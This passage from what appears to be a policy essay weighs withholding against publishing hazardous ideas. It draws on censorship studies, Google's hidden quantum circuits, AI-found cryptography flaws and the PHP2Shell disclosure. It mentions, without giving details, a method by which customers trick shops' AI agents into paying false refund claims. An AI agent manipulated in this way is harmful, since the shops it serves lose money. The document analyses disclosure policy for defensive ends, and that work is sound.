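American book bans come close to such a list, because free speech groups record them whether or not anyone else takes notice. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) used monthly lending figures for 38 states, obtained from a library supplier, to compare the 25 books that schools and public libraries had banned most often with 349 other books that had similar lending figures beforehand. Lending of a banned book rose by about 12 percent relative to the comparison group in the six months after its first ban. It rose by 11.2 percent even in states with no bans.

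For the other 443 banned books in its data, the team estimated that lending rose by about 1 percent, which could easily be chance. Most of these books had been banned only in groups of eight or more titles, and they received much less coverage in the news and on Twitter. Even among the top 25, the increase was concentrated in books by less experienced authors and books that were prominent on Twitter. Lending rose by roughly 25 percent for both groups and hardly at all for the rest. When an author is already well known, readers learn little new from a ban.

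The team chose the 25 titles by the number of bans each collected over a whole year. This may exaggerate the effect of a ban, because a book that becomes famous after one ban may attract more bans as a result. The lending figures also cover whole states, while the bans applied to single school districts or libraries, so the figures can't show whether children in the affected schools read the books less, which was the purpose of the bans. The study does measure well how publicity affected people who could still borrow the books.

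Sales figures show a similar pattern. The market research firm NPD found that sales of *Maus*, a comic book about the Holocaust, rose 50 percent after a Tennessee school board's ban made national news, according to School Library Journal's *Banned Books Gender Queer Maus Antiracist Baby See Jump in Sales*. But only half of recently banned books sold more than before, which is about what one would expect from ordinary fluctuations in sales if bans had no effect. Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues (2024) studied the bans of the 2021–2022 school year in *Book bans in political context*. According to a summary of the work, Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children’s Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*, the bans had little effect on state or national interest in the books, as measured by Google searches and sales.

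Governments that punish the speaker get a more mixed result. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, used more than 300 million tweets to compare what people wrote before and after the government imprisoned 36 well-known Saudis for their online writing. The prisoners who had been released by the end of the study wrote less and stopped calling for reform. But the arrests drew more attention to their cause. People who had engaged with them on Twitter criticised the monarchy more and called more often for political change, and other prominent critics carried on as before.

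Pan and Siegel chose arrests that the press had widely reported, because an arrest can affect the public only if people know about it. Their result therefore applies to open repression. If a government quietly warned a critic, the warning would not appear in their data, and the critic's followers would not know there was anything to protest.

### When people do not look

An experiment in China tested what happens when suppression draws no public attention and the obstacle is then removed. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of them free tools to bypass internet censorship for 18 months and could see which foreign websites these students visited. Nearly half of the students who got only the tools never used them, and almost none of those who did use them spent time on blocked news sites. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing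 Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that fewer than 5 percent used the tool to read foreign news.

Another group of students got the same tools and four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign websites and then through news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. About 23 percent of them later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how valuable the blocked news would be to them, rather than being afraid of the authorities or permanently uninterested in politics. Yang told the American Economic Association in an interview that opponents of censorship need to tell people where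 to look.

Removing a barrier did very little, while a modest reason to look had a lasting effect. This suggests that someone who hopes a hazardous idea will stay obscure should worry more about drawing attention to it than about leaving it accessible. News also spread only moderately between friends. If a student read about a censored event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

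The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that the Chinese government relies on this lack of demand. It can slow down a foreign website instead of banning people from reading it. Most readers are impatient and go elsewhere, often without realising that anyone has interfered. A determined reader can get past such small obstacles, but they give that reader no dramatic event to react to.

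Obstacles work less well against people who already know what they are missing. The evidence comes from a study of Instagram users by Hobbs and Roberts (2018). On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. In a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53 percent who kept posting needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around the block. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China in a single day. The software also let people reach sites that the government had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts in mainland China rose more than sixfold that day, and many more people read blocked Wikipedia pages on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown.

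Instagram lost almost half of its active users in China after the block, though people often cite this as a case of the Streisand effect. Use of other blocked sites rose because millions of people had an Instagram habit they wanted to keep, no Chinese service was a good substitute, and the government did not punish people for using a VPN. Nobody has a habit of using an unpublished idea, so the comparison is more relevant to withdrawing a popular AI model or piece of code, whose users may go to less careful suppliers and find worse things there.

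### Removing, refusing and keeping quiet

Almost all of this evidence concerns forced removal, in which somebody with power tries to take away what another person has already made public, or to punish them for it. The victim can complain, the audience feels cheated, and curious people can usually find a copy, so all three mechanisms can operate. Even so, the better studies found a backlash mainly where suppression was conspicuous. It was modest for the most publicised books and negligible for the rest.

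Researchers might instead announce that they have found a dangerous method and will not reveal it, as when scientists reported a new botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence. Few people will be outraged on behalf of someone who chose to keep quiet, but the announcement can still make news, and readers learn from it that the method exists and is worth finding. None of the studies above measured this effect. The evidence consists of individual cases, including quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney's report of a Streisand effect in his field.

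How much a refusal reveals depends on how easily readers can find or work out what was withheld. The photograph of Streisand's house was already online, and Twitter users only had to look up a question in Parliament. Someone who hears that an unpublished method exists must still work it out. That may take an expert months, but if the announcement hints at the topic, a language model may do it in an afternoon.

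With quiet non-publication, the researcher tells nobody except perhaps the people who can build a defence. The public doesn't notice the silence, so it can't react to it as news, as a sign of value or as an insult. IBM, for example, kept quiet for about 20 years about why it had strengthened the Data Encryption Standard. The selection problem applies here too, since historians know about this silence only because IBM eventually explained it. No researcher can count the ideas that people kept to themselves, or how many of those leaked.

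A secret can be exposed by accident. Colleagues may notice that someone has dropped a project, or a person who received a private warning may mention it to a friend. The leak can do harm without reaching the newspapers. When a diving company sued the owners of a scuba forum over complaints about its equipment, the lawsuit never made national news, but divers, who were the company's customers, heard about it. Likewise, gossip among a few hundred people who build AI agents, or on a single criminal forum, could undo the benefit of withholding a method.

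### Deciding about an unpublished idea

The Streisand effect is a much stronger reason to withhold quietly than to publish, because publishing also draws attention and gives away the content. In the delay model, a private warning to the suppliers of the AI agents, followed by silence, averts 79 percent of the harm from the refund fraud method. Suppose the researcher gives the same warning but also announces that they are keeping a method secret. If the announcement raises the rate at which others publish the method by 12 percent, a figure borrowed from the banned books for lack of a better one, withholding still averts 77 percent of the harm. If it raises the rate tenfold, withholding averts 20 percent, while publishing would avert none.

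This comparison assumes that the idea attracts the same number of misusers however it comes out, but a sensational refusal to share it could attract more. Six people might download an obscure technical paper, while thousands might try a method that became famous because someone would not reveal it. A researcher who can't avoid a public fight over an idea, for instance because a journalist already has it, may therefore do less harm by letting it appear without comment. Kidder gave the American government similar advice about the hydrogen bomb article.

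Withholding an idea draws less attention if nobody expects a publication. AI companies leave many methods out of their papers for commercial reasons, so readers learn little from one more omission. Cancelling a talk already promised on the subject would prompt questions, but the researcher could speak about a harmless part of the work instead. If a policy requires a record of each decision to withhold, outsiders learn much less from an entry that leaves out the topic than from one that names it. Leaving it out also makes the decision harder for the public to check, but an independent reviewer could see the full entry.

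The evidence is most discouraging for a researcher who wants to remove what other people have posted. In the refund fraud example, half of the method is in a blog post that few people seem to have read. A lawyer's letter would be the approach most likely to attract readers to the post, since the blogger could publish the letter. A polite private request is less likely to cause offence, but the blogger would still learn that the post is more important than they thought, and if they didn't know about the conference paper, they might start looking for the missing half. Unless fraudsters are likely to find the post soon, the researcher would probably do better to leave it alone and help the companies fix their agents.

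## Announcing a result while keeping the method secret

A private warning works well when a few companies can build the defence, as with the suppliers of the shops' AI agents. Other defences require thousands of organisations to replace software or equipment, and few will pay for that without a reason. Researchers who need to persuade them sometimes announce what they have achieved but not how. Defenders then learn how urgent the danger is, but misusers still have to work out the method. However, the news that something works can be the most useful part of an idea to misusers.

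### The value of knowing that something works

A researcher who has been stuck on a problem for a year often can't tell whether it is hard or impossible. To use invented numbers, suppose a team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain attack exists, and that if it does, a year's work has an even chance of finding it. The year then has only a 5 percent chance of success, so the team may never start. If it tries and fails, it should lower its estimate that the attack exists to about 5 percent, and it will probably give up. Once the team learns for certain that the attack exists, the same year of work has a 50 percent chance of success, ten times higher than before, and a failed year would no longer make the team doubt that there is something to find.

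People can also learn from an announcement where to look, which matters most for ideas that nobody else has thought of. If the researcher in the refund fraud example announced only that customers can trick AI agents into paying false claims, fraudsters would have much of the idea. Cryptographers who hear of a better attack on a famous code learn less, because the code was always an obvious target, but they do get a reason to spend more time on it. If the announcement includes a figure, such as the cost of the attack, they can also tell how close they are to matching it.

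### Google's hidden circuits

In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google Quantum AI, found a way to cut the resources needed for a quantum attack on elliptic curve cryptography to about a tenth. Web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies rely on this cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break it, but nobody has built one. Gidney had published similar improvements before, because people who plan defences need to know what resources an attack would take. Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that this time he met objections. He thought a capable machine was unlikely within the next few years but gave it more than a 10 percent chance. If one arrived that soon, some companies would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders.

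As a compromise, the team announced the result on 31 March 2026 but kept back the circuits, the step-by-step instructions a quantum computer would follow. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that an attack could run on 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, with at most 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations. On plausible hardware, it would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of earlier estimates, and would run in minutes.

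They published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits. Such a proof convinces people that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The other person then says whether they were swapped. Someone who was guessing would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers convince the friend that the balls differ. The friend still doesn't know which colour each one is.

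Google's proof does something similar for a calculation. A public program takes a circuit, tests it on random inputs and counts its qubits and operations. Google ran the program on its secret circuits and published a proof of the results that anyone can check without seeing the circuits.

Babbush and colleagues argued that quantum computers had advanced so far that it was "prudent to stop publishing details" of better attacks, but that defenders still needed trustworthy estimates to see how close the danger was. Coordinated disclosure usually waits for a fix, but replacing cryptography is exceptionally difficult. The team also worried that an unsupported claim that someone can break a cryptocurrency could itself do damage, because a cryptocurrency keeps its value only while people trust it. The proof let others check the estimates without relying on Google's word. Babbush and Neven (2026),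 in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, added that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to do the same.

Two months later André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published comparable circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). He reported that they used about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 percent fewer of the resource-intensive operations. He released the full design and code, as earlier papers in the field had done, so that others could reproduce the result. He did not discuss Google's arguments for secrecy, which he considered too large a subject for the paper.

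His main idea came from *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, which the Google team had published in October 2025. That paper deals with a different problem that quantum computers should solve much faster than ordinary ones. The two calculations share a step that takes a lot of computation, and the earlier paper explained how to reduce the amount needed. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its previous papers and putting "two and two together", and that it did not expect the secret to last the year. Like the refund fraud method, the idea was already public in parts, and after the announcement readers also knew that the parts were worth combining.

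### Gidney's case for publishing openly

Gidney now thinks researchers should publish such results in full, for three reasons. First, refusing to share a solution attracts attention (the Streisand effect). Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Second, knowing that a solution exists can be enough to let someone find it. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Third, a proof reveals who holds the secret, and somebody could use violence to get it from them.

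Schrottenloher's success is only weak evidence for the argument about attention, because he already knew the problem well. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that Schrottenloher had also co-written a paper for a 2026 conference on attacking the same cryptography with very few qubits. He probably started that work before Google's announcement. The announcement may have changed what he did next, but it did not bring him into the field.

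Work by newcomers is better evidence. Gidney says that Google's paper led directly to a public contest to design better circuits. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive reports a company founder's claim that two students using AI agents got about 80 percent of the way to Google's result in a weekend. The founder was launching a public challenge at the time, so the figure deserves some caution. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) described a design that needs fewer logical qubits than Google's smallest (835 compared with 1,175) but about 24 times as many operations.

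Still, nobody knows how many of these people would have worked on the problem if Google had published everything. The news that cryptocurrencies would be easier to break than experts had thought might have attracted many of them anyway. The Dantzig argument has a similar limit, because readers of an open paper also learn that a solution exists. Like the Streisand effect in general, both arguments are reasons to say nothing instead of announcing a result, but they aren't reasons to publish the method.

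Publishing openly is therefore better only if secrecy achieves too little to justify its drawbacks. In this case Gidney is probably right that it achieved almost nothing. Nobody could have used the circuits in those two months, because no existing machine can run them. To prevent an attack, the secret would have to last until such a machine exists. Suppose the machine is three years away. Under the delay model, the secret has an 84 percent chance of lasting that long if the average wait for another publication is 17 years. The chance falls to 5 percent if the average wait is one year, and to practically zero if it is two months.

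Two months can matter much more when people can use a method immediately. If the refund fraud method stayed hidden for two months on average after an announcement, and the suppliers needed three months to fix their agents, withholding it would avert about half the harm. Gidney's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to every hazardous idea.

The case provides no evidence about coercion. Gidney makes the coercion argument about a world where quantum computers capable of the attack already exist, which would make the secret far more valuable. Publishing the method would remove the danger, since there would be no secret left to extract. Saying nothing at all would also reduce it, because outsiders wouldn't know whom to threaten.

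The experiment also revealed a practical problem with the proof. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm looked for bugs that would make Google's public program miscount the resources a circuit uses. Ivezic reports that the firm forged a proof for a circuit that supposedly used none of the resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the bugs, and Schrottenloher's work supports the original estimates. But until the fix, a proof could pass Google's checks even if no working circuit existed, so outsiders had to trust either that Google's program was correct or that Google was telling the truth.

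We can't separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the team's earlier paper using only one case. A fairer test would need a hidden result whose main idea was not already in print. The attack that IBM kept secret came closer to meeting that condition, but IBM had not announced anything.

### How soon rivals matched AI models

AI companies often announce what a model can do while withholding the model or how they trained it. They may do this for safety, to protect their business, or both. Rivals can learn from the announcement whatever the reason.

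| Model | What the company announced | What it withheld | How long until others had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | A model that wrote unusually fluent text, with a paper about it | The full model, its training data and the training code | Six months, when two recent graduates released a model of the same size |
| o1 (OpenAI, September 2024) | A model that reasoned at length before answering, with evidence that more training and more thinking time both helped | The model, the details of its training and its raw reasoning | Four months, when DeepSeek released R1 and described its method |
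| Mythos (Anthropic, April 2026) | A model with exceptional hacking ability | The model, except from selected organisations | About a month, when OpenAI had a similar model with restricted access |

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam, so it released a small version first, larger ones in May and August 2019, and the full model in November. OpenAI's paper had already explained the general approach, so anyone who wanted to copy the model mainly needed computing power and time. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own version. They estimated that the computing would have cost about $50,000, which many organisations could afford, though most individuals could not.

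In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, although his version turned out to be weaker than he had thought. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show that the delay prevented harm, since the model may never have been very useful for the misuses OpenAI feared.

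OpenAI also kept the method secret when it announced o1. It said the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good answers. It published charts showing that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. Much like Google's cost estimates, these charts showed other laboratories that a particular kind of effort was worthwhile.

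In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek let anyone download the model, and its paper described the training. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in early 2024, months before OpenAI's announcement, so it already had relevant work to build on. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, some of DeepSeek's gains came from OpenAI's products rather than independent discovery.

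Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Alliance News' *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* (2026) reports that the company gave access to a small group of trusted organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could secure important software. About a month later, OpenAI offered a specialised cybersecurity model only to defenders of critical infrastructure. A month is too short to develop such a model from scratch, so OpenAI must already have been close to having one.

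That month also doesn't measure how long misusers had to wait, because OpenAI restricted its model too. According to the same report, Google had just stopped a criminal group that had used an AI model to discover a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google thought the model was probably neither Mythos nor its own Gemini. Some criminals could therefore already find flaws with other models, which limits what Anthropic could achieve by restricting Mythos. But a stronger model might still have helped them find more flaws, or more serious ones.

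Delays of one to six months before rivals caught up suggest that a company seldom keeps a well-publicised advance to itself for long. But famous cases tend to be those where rivals caught up quickly, and in each of these cases the rivals were already pursuing the same obvious goal, a better language model.

### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

The most serious recent case began in November 2026, when people speculated online for two weeks that an AI company had secretly broken a widely used form of encryption. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported on 29 November that researchers had set up a group to assess such advances. The speculation had grown when an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a page on the group's website for a statement it had not yet published. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic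 Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that the rumours spread to Elon Musk and that Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining the claims.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. An internal version of its Claude model had found the results. One paper described a theoretical attack, and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Because Anthropic had published the details, outside experts could quickly judge that the attack posed no practical danger.

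There was a second discovery, although the first had seemed to explain the rumours. On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, and that these, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, were "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The two statements are compatible, since a danger can be serious without being immediate, but many people found them confusing.

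The *Financial Times* reported the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic had made the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always been there because they lie in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies had promptly told the US government and discussed with it what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they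 made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is evidence that others could too. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had given dates or said whether they had found the same weaknesses. Without that information, outsiders can't estimate the rediscovery rate. The companies warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

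A rival could learn from these statements that AI models can find real weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. The best laboratories may have gained little, since cryptography is an obvious thing to try and they had seen AI solve other famous problems that autumn. Weaker groups may have gained more, because they now know that the search can succeed. Anyone who wants to steal the method also knows which two companies have it. This is a milder form of Gidney's point about coercion. The companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models.

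Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries broke them completely or only made them somewhat weaker than experts had believed. This gave rivals much less direction than Google had, since Google named the exact type of cryptography and the resources needed to attack it. But it also gave defenders and the public less information. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports that people filled the information vacuum with increasingly dire predictions, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrency prices plunged. An American official told them that bank accounts were not being drained and that people did not need to hoard food.

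In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argued that officials had handled the disclosure badly. He complained that the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards had said very little, while experts who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. He feared that panic would lead to a rushed and expensive replacement of cryptography that could take important systems down. He also said a cryptography specialist had tried to infer the discovery from the algorithms mentioned in the NSA's guidance. Whether or not the inference was right, officials reveal more about where a weakness is when they tell people more precisely what to replace.

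A private warning alone could not have solved the problem, because so many organisations must replace their cryptography. Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had told *Nature* that a company with a practical attack should reveal that it exists, withhold the details and give the world time to switch. The American government could have cited only quantum computers when asking organisations to hurry, as President Trump had done in a June executive order. That would have revealed less, but a new reason was probably more likely to make people act. By December, the rumours had also made complete silence difficult.

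OpenAI and Anthropic plan to replace their cryptography by the middle of 2027, and less well-equipped organisations will probably need longer. If the full transition took three years and someone else would publish the method after six months on average, withholding it would avert about 17 percent of the harm, or six months of misuse, under the delay model. Both durations are guesses, and the model assumes that misusers could start immediately, which the official statements suggest they could not. Even so, six months could be valuable for the systems that protect banking and private messages. The benefit would be smaller if a foreign intelligence agency had already found the weaknesses.

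## What defenders gained from the disclosure of software flaws

Organisations will need years to replace weak cryptography, but they can usually repair an ordinary software flaw much faster. Under coordinated disclosure, the software's maker prepares a fix, called a patch, before the public learns of the flaw. Security researchers took decades to settle on this routine, and in that time they made most of the claims that AI researchers now make about hazardous ideas. Economists and engineers have since measured some of the effects.

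The claim that attackers already know about flaws is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs publicly picked some of the best locks in England, and people complained that discussing such weaknesses would help burglars. *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, which Charles Tomlinson edited in 1853, answered that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them", which implied that only honest people would learn anything new.

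### From private reports to deadlines

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The American government responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre took reports of flaws in confidence, passed them to the software's makers and published a warning once a fix existed. It set no deadline, so makers could leave a flaw unrepaired indefinitely.

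Researchers who had lost patience with this started posting flaws on Bugtraq, a public mailing list founded in 1993, sometimes with working attack code. Supporters of full disclosure repeated the lock book's argument that criminals traded such knowledge among themselves, so silence kept it only from the victims. They added that users who knew about a flaw could at least switch off the affected program, and that public embarrassment made companies act. Software companies often dismissed a reported flaw as theoretical until somebody published a working attack.

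Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the case against detailed disclosure in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He argued that administrators don't need to know how to attack a system to protect it, so detailed instructions mainly help attackers. Several worms had spread that year through flaws whose details researchers had published. One of them, Code Red, infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. A security company had described the flaw it used a month earlier, on the day Microsoft released the patch. Culp's opponents could reply that the victims had a month to install the patch but didn't. Both points are correct, and together they suggest that the benefit of publishing depends on how quickly people install the fix.

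Deadlines were a compromise between publishing flaws immediately and keeping them secret until the maker fixed them. In 2000 CERT began publishing flaws 45 days after it received a report, whether or not the maker had finished a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, made 90 days the best-known standard after it started in 2014. Since 2021 it has usually waited another 30 days to publish the technical details if the maker meets the deadline, so that users have time to install the patch.

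A disclosure deadline keeps the threat of publication that full disclosure relied on, but gives the maker time to fix the flaw first. It makes sense if attackers probably don't know about the flaw yet but might find it within months. Google's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that makers fixed 93 percent of the 376 flaws Project Zero had reported under its deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Makers may have become faster for other reasons too, so these figures can't show how much the deadline achieved.

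### What the measurements found

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to isolating the effect of publication. It uses records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly software makers released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Makers of open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, were faster than others, and all makers responded faster to severe flaws.

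Publication also brings attacks. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that, after allowing for the passage of time, a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks. A patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. A patch reveals the flaw to skilled attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

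The best-known evidence on whether attackers know about flaws before disclosure comes from *Before We Knew It*, by Bilge and Dumitraș (2012). They searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, and for 11 of these, nobody had previously known that the attacks began so early. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted two and a half years. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

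Supporters of full disclosure can cite the 312 days during which attackers could exploit flaws that defenders didn't know about, while opponents can cite the rise in attacks after disclosure. The two findings are compatible because they describe different attackers. Before disclosure, a few capable groups mostly used the flaws against a small number of chosen targets, and afterwards anyone could use them.

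The 312-day figure also covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used secretly, so it doesn't mean that attackers usually know about a flaw before the public does. But Bilge and Dumitraș could detect only attacks that left a recognisable program on a computer, so they must have missed some.

These results bear on whether a finder should publish a flaw or report it privately to the maker. Suppose a maker takes 75 days on average to fix a flaw reported privately. If publication makes a patch two and a half times as likely on any given day, the average falls to 30 days. Publishing gives every attacker 30 days to use the flaw, while a private report gives 75 days only to those who already know of it. The private report does less harm unless these early attackers account for more than 40 percent of the harm that all attackers would do in the same time.

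If daily attacks rise a thousandfold after disclosure, the early attackers were making about 0.1 percent of the later number. That is far below 40 percent, but the number of attacks is a poor measure of harm, because a single undetected attack on a foreign ministry may do more damage than thousands of crude attempts that fail. The calculation also leaves out the chance that somebody else will publish first, and it assumes that users install the patch at once. Even so, premise 1 justifies immediate publication only if it is true of attackers who would do a large share of the damage, not just of some group of attackers.

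### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, had to fix two flaws that let an outsider take control of a server without a password. The case, known as PHP2Shell, tested coordinated disclosure at a time when AI can find flaws quickly.

Part of the idea behind one PHP flaw had been in circulation for two years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024, while repairing something else that an outside audit had found. The developers suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit it but knew of no way to do so. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking other people's programs. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months.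 The foundation called the delay a structural failure.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack on PHP. Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), gave open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it 13 days later. Because the first two reports came from one programme, they are weaker evidence of independent rediscovery than two unconnected reports would be. From 11 August, the repair was the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security.

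Software makers dismissed theoretical flaws in the same way in the 1990s, and supporters of full disclosure were right that a working attack gets a faster response. But this demonstration was private, and PHP released its patches 71 days after Calif's report without first giving attackers the method.

The secret began to come out in the final week before disclosure. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that one of the original researchers told the software company Chainguard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's staff found the same problem that night, using their own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. The next day, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026), decoy servers that Amazon runs to observe criminals recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws. Amazon could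 not tell how the attacker had learned of them.

On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, and PHP moved its release forward by a day. Half an hour after PHP announced the change, Calif accidentally posted a video of its attack. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) reports that people kept sharing the video after Calif deleted it, and that the foundation thinks it helped others write attack code faster. Chainguard, which had received the patch in confidence, published software containing it at 07:41 on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed time.

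Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, gave three reasons. His team had found the flaw with very little effort, much about the coming patches was already public, and other security companies had told him that attacks were under way. This is the argument that withholding is pointless, applied to a six-hour delay. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that nobody had confirmed a working attack and that people were only probing. Barnes agreed with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing, so if that were reason enough to end secrecy, nothing could be kept secret.

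Lorenc had some grounds for thinking attackers were close. Amazon had recorded attack code from several sources since about two o'clock that morning, though it could not tell whether the code would have worked on real systems. His decision made people who could switch to Chainguard's version safe six hours sooner, but it put other PHP users at greater risk. Most had to wait for their own suppliers, who were still preparing the update, while any attacker could study Chainguard's version to see what had changed. Close to 100 companies had agreed to wait, but the company most willing to act alone set the disclosure date for all of them.

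### The attacks that followed

Hundreds of websites went offline in anticipation, including those of French public bodies and the University of Vienna. Attacks then grew much as Bilge and Dumitraș would have predicted. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said it saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. That is roughly a hundredfold rise in the hourly rate. The total reached hundreds of thousands within two hours and later millions.

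Few of these attempts seem to have succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on decoy servers a researcher had left deliberately vulnerable, but no mass exploitation. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries and entered a network connected to the American government. If this is right, a capable group did real damage within a week of the announcement.

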